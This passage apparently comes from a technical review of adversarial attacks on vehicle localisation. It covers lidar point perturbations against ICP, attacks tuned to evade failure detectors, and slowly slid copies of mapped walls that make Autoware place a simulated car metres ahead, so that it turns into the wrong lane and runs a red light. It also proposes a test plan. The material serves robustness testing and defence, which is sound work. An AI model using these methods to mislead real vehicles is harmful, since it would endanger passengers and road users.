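When a formula for the worst case would require too many simplifications, researchers can search for it instead. In *Prepared for the Worst*, Zhang, Laconte and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to move the points of a lidar scan so that the iterative closest point (ICP) algorithm made the largest possible error. Training rewarded the network for pose error and penalised it for moving points beyond a set distance. The ICP algorithm under attack ran many steps, used a Cauchy loss and ignored pairs of points more than 5 metres apart.

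The network was trained on two drives from the Boreas dataset and tested on four others, about 32 kilometres in all. There were two simple baseline attacks: one shifted the whole scan, and the other moved each point perpendicular to the surface it lay on. The table gives the average position error in metres.

| Allowed movement | Whole scan shifted | Points moved off their surfaces | Learned attack | Learned attack worse than surface attack |
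|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.16 | 1.31 | 1.86 | 98% of cases |
| 3 m | 3.14 | 3.57 | 4.47 | 95% |
| 5 m | 5.07 | 5.21 | 6.48 | 88% |

The headline figure of 88% is the lowest in this comparison. The baselines are weak, as the researchers acknowledge by calling them heuristic. An attacker needs no skill to shift the estimate by about a metre, since shifting the whole scan by a metre does so. The study also excludes runs in which ICP did not converge, which may include some of the most dangerous.

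The attack alters recorded scans and can move every point in them, which no roadside object could do. Its practical use is to show where localisation is weak. When points were moved by up to 1 metre, errors stayed below 2.2 metres on most of the route but reached 3 to 5 metres in some places, typically near car parks with few landmarks. A stretch with trees on both sides was much less vulnerable.

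The learned attack and the formula found similar errors in many places, but the formula found larger ones beside buildings. The learned attack found larger errors in less regular surroundings, so the formula underestimated the possible error there. A search shows that an error of a certain size is possible, but a better search might find a larger one.

### Attacks designed against the defence

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. The attacker looks for the largest pose error that a failure detector would not reject. Zhang and colleagues point out that testers can use their limit on movement for this purpose by setting it at the level where the detector would reject the result.

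The lane example included a small adaptive attack, because the planted features were at about 0.58 metres, where they did the most damage possible under Tukey's cut-off. To compare losses fairly, researchers must redesign the attack for each one. Otherwise, the loss that differs most from the one the attack was designed against may get the best result.

Chen and colleagues' texture alarm has not been tested against an adaptive attack. It detected nearly all of their own posters, but the network that generated them was not trained to evade it. An adaptive attack would add the alarm's score to the network's objective to penalise designs that look abnormal.

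Weak baselines are common in the camera studies. Nemcovsky et al. and Brand et al. included controls such as random patches or plain billboards, but Chen et al. and the GCN-SLAM study reported no such controls.

Other results can be mistaken for physical tests. The 713% figure from Chen and colleagues, noted earlier, came from a digitally pasted patch. Nemcovsky and colleagues also used digital patches, although their study has the word "physical" in its title. Digital patches are a reasonable first step, but results from them should not be grouped with results from driving past printed patches.

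Measuring a detector's false alarm rate takes far more attack-free driving than these studies include. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 1,000 kilometres, a tester needs about 3,000 kilometres without a false alarm, because a detector with exactly that rate would have a chance of only $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$ of raising none over that distance. The 62 attack-free scenarios of Chen and colleagues cover far less than that.

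None of the camera studies discussed here varies the robust loss and the share of planted features together. Ebine and colleagues varied how much of the view their screen filled, but left ORB-SLAM3 unchanged. Zhang cites a 2015 study in which MacTavish and Barfoot compared robust losses for false camera matches. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025) credits that study with the first evidence in robotics that adaptive losses reject outliers better. This kind of outlier rejection deals with wrong matches in general, of which an adversary's matches are a special case.

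### Which error to measure

Most of the camera studies report an RMSE over the whole route, which is a poor measure of whether a car would stay in its lane. In a lane 3.7 metres wide, a centred car 1.9 metres wide has 0.9 metres to spare on each side.

If a position estimate is always 0.3 metres too far to one side during a one-minute drive, its RMSE is 0.30 metres. If the estimate is instead perfect except for two seconds, when it is off by 1.5 metres, the RMSE is lower, at 0.27 metres, yet only this second error is large enough to take the car out of its lane. SLAM evaluations also often shift and rotate the estimated path to fit the true one before calculating the error, which would remove the constant offset completely.

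The direction of the error matters too. Being 2 metres too far forward on a straight road is usually harmless, while 2 metres to the side puts the car in the next lane. Laconte and colleagues therefore set separate limits for each coordinate. A heading error of one degree becomes a sideways error of 0.87 metres over 50 metres.

Whether a car leaves its lane depends on how long a sideways error lasts as well as its peak size, because the car needs time to follow a false estimate. If the controller moves the car sideways at 0.5 metres per second, the two-second error carries it 1 metre, just over the line. The car would move only half a metre and stay in its lane if the same error lasted one second.

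Lost tracking needs to be plotted separately from pose error. If a study drops the frames where tracking failed, a stronger attack can appear milder because the worst cases are left out of the average. If it repeats the last known pose instead, as the GCN-SLAM study did, the error depends on how far the camera has moved since that pose.

### From a false position to the wrong lane

In *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper, Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) tested how a lidar attack affects driving behaviour, using the open-source Autoware software in a simulator. Autoware's localiser divides the map into small cells, describes the points in each cell by a normal distribution, and finds the pose at which the scan best fits these distributions. It ignores scan points with no map cell nearby, so an attacker gains nothing by adding points in the middle of the road, but can copy a mapped wall or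 pole and slowly slide the copy along.

In the first tests, the simulated car stood at a traffic light while the false structure moved at 0.1 metres per second. The table gives the largest position error, averaged over five trials, with and without speed and inertial data.

| Scene | False points in the scan | Lidar alone | With motion sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan | 72 of 592 | 9.0 m | 7.0 m |
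| City | 28 of 306 | 23.9 m | 7.1 m |
| Rural, with a cottage | 5 of 305 | 13.4 m | 12.3 m |
| Rural, with two poles | 6 of 297 | 8.7 m | 8.7 m |

In the cottage scene, fewer than 2% of the points were false. Most of the remaining points evidently did little to determine the car's forward position. The earlier eight-feature example had a similar weakness, with only a few sideways features.

The motion sensors showed that the car was stationary, but the position estimate moved by at least 7 metres. Wheel data therefore protect a vehicle only if the filter gives them enough weight when they contradict the map matching.

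The paper's headline error of 23 metres comes from the city scene without motion sensors. The position error closely followed the movement of the false wall, so at 0.1 metres per second an error that large would have taken about four minutes to build up, longer than most red lights last.

The driving tests used smaller errors. On a map for left-hand traffic, the researchers shifted a wall by about 5 metres before a right turn and 6 metres before a left turn. The software estimated that the car was further ahead than it was, so the car turned too early. On the right turn, an error of 4.9 metres sent it into the opposing lane. On the left turn, an error of 6.4 metres sent it onto the pavement, where it stopped when it detected guardrails and plants. In both cases the car did not stop for the traffic light because the software placed it beyond the stop line.

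These outcomes could not have been predicted from an RMSE, because they depended on the direction of the errors and the shape of the road. The errors pointed forward, which would have mattered little on a straight road, but in the turn they sent the car sideways off course. The study used a simulator in which a moving object produced the false points and the motion sensors were perfect, so it does not show that the attack works on a real road.

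### A test plan for one camera pose estimator

The plan below shows one way a camera study could combine these elements. It is for an estimator that matches camera features to a fixed map, and it assumes an adversary who knows the loss, the cut-off and the map. The numbers are suggestions.

| Part of the test | Choice |
|---|---|
| Data | 500 consecutive frames with about 200 matches each and a surveyed true pose |
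| Adversary's budget | 0% to 60% of matches, in steps of 10, on at most three objects |
| Accidental mismatches | 0%, 30% or 60% of the remaining matches |
| Estimators | Least squares and RANSAC; Huber, Cauchy, Tukey and truncated least squares, each at a loose and a tight setting |
| Starting points | True pose; motion prediction; 0.3 metres to the side; the adversary's pose |
| Attacks | Scattered errors; one distant false pose; the most damaging residuals for each estimator; a slow drift |

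The scattered errors serve as the control: if an estimator fails as badly against them as against the attack, the adversary's design has added nothing. A physical test of the planted objects would also need the same objects with ordinary pictures on them.

The table describes 3,360 combinations, which require 1.68 million pose calculations. At 5 milliseconds each, the calculations take under two and a half hours. Searching for the most damaging residuals might take 50 calculations per pose, which adds a little over a day.

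A version with one unknown can be worked out by hand. Ten features measure the sideways position directly, with noise of 5 centimetres. The genuine ones are exactly right in this example, and the adversary places all the planted ones at the most damaging value. Huber, Cauchy and Tukey are tuned for 95% efficiency, and truncated least squares cuts off at 2.58 standard deviations. The table gives the largest error in centimetres.

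| Planted features | Huber | Cauchy, started at the truth | Tukey, started at the truth | Truncated least squares, best solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 2 of 10 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 3 of 10 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 4 of 10 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 6 of 10 | No limit | 40 | 22 | No limit |

With up to four planted features, the choice among the first three losses makes little difference. Truncated least squares does worst because a feature just inside its cut-off still has full weight. With six, the error of the Cauchy and Tukey estimates is limited only because they start at the true pose. If they start at a distant planted value instead, a single planted feature is enough to make their error unbounded. A test that starts every estimator at the true pose would not reveal this failure.

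For a full camera pose, the main graph would plot the largest and 95th-percentile sideways errors against the share of planted features, with one curve per loss and starting point. A second graph would show the share of frames without a pose. For the slow drift, a graph of sideways error over time, with a line at 0.9 metres, would show how long the vehicle has before it could leave its lane. A map of the route could mark the smallest number of objects that causes an error of 10 centimetres at each point.

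Further tests should focus on places where one object is enough to disrupt localisation. They should start with printed objects on a closed road, then move to a simulation in which the position estimate steers the vehicle. The simulation should include the wheel and inertial sensors and record whether the vehicle leaves its lane, misses a stop line or stops safely.
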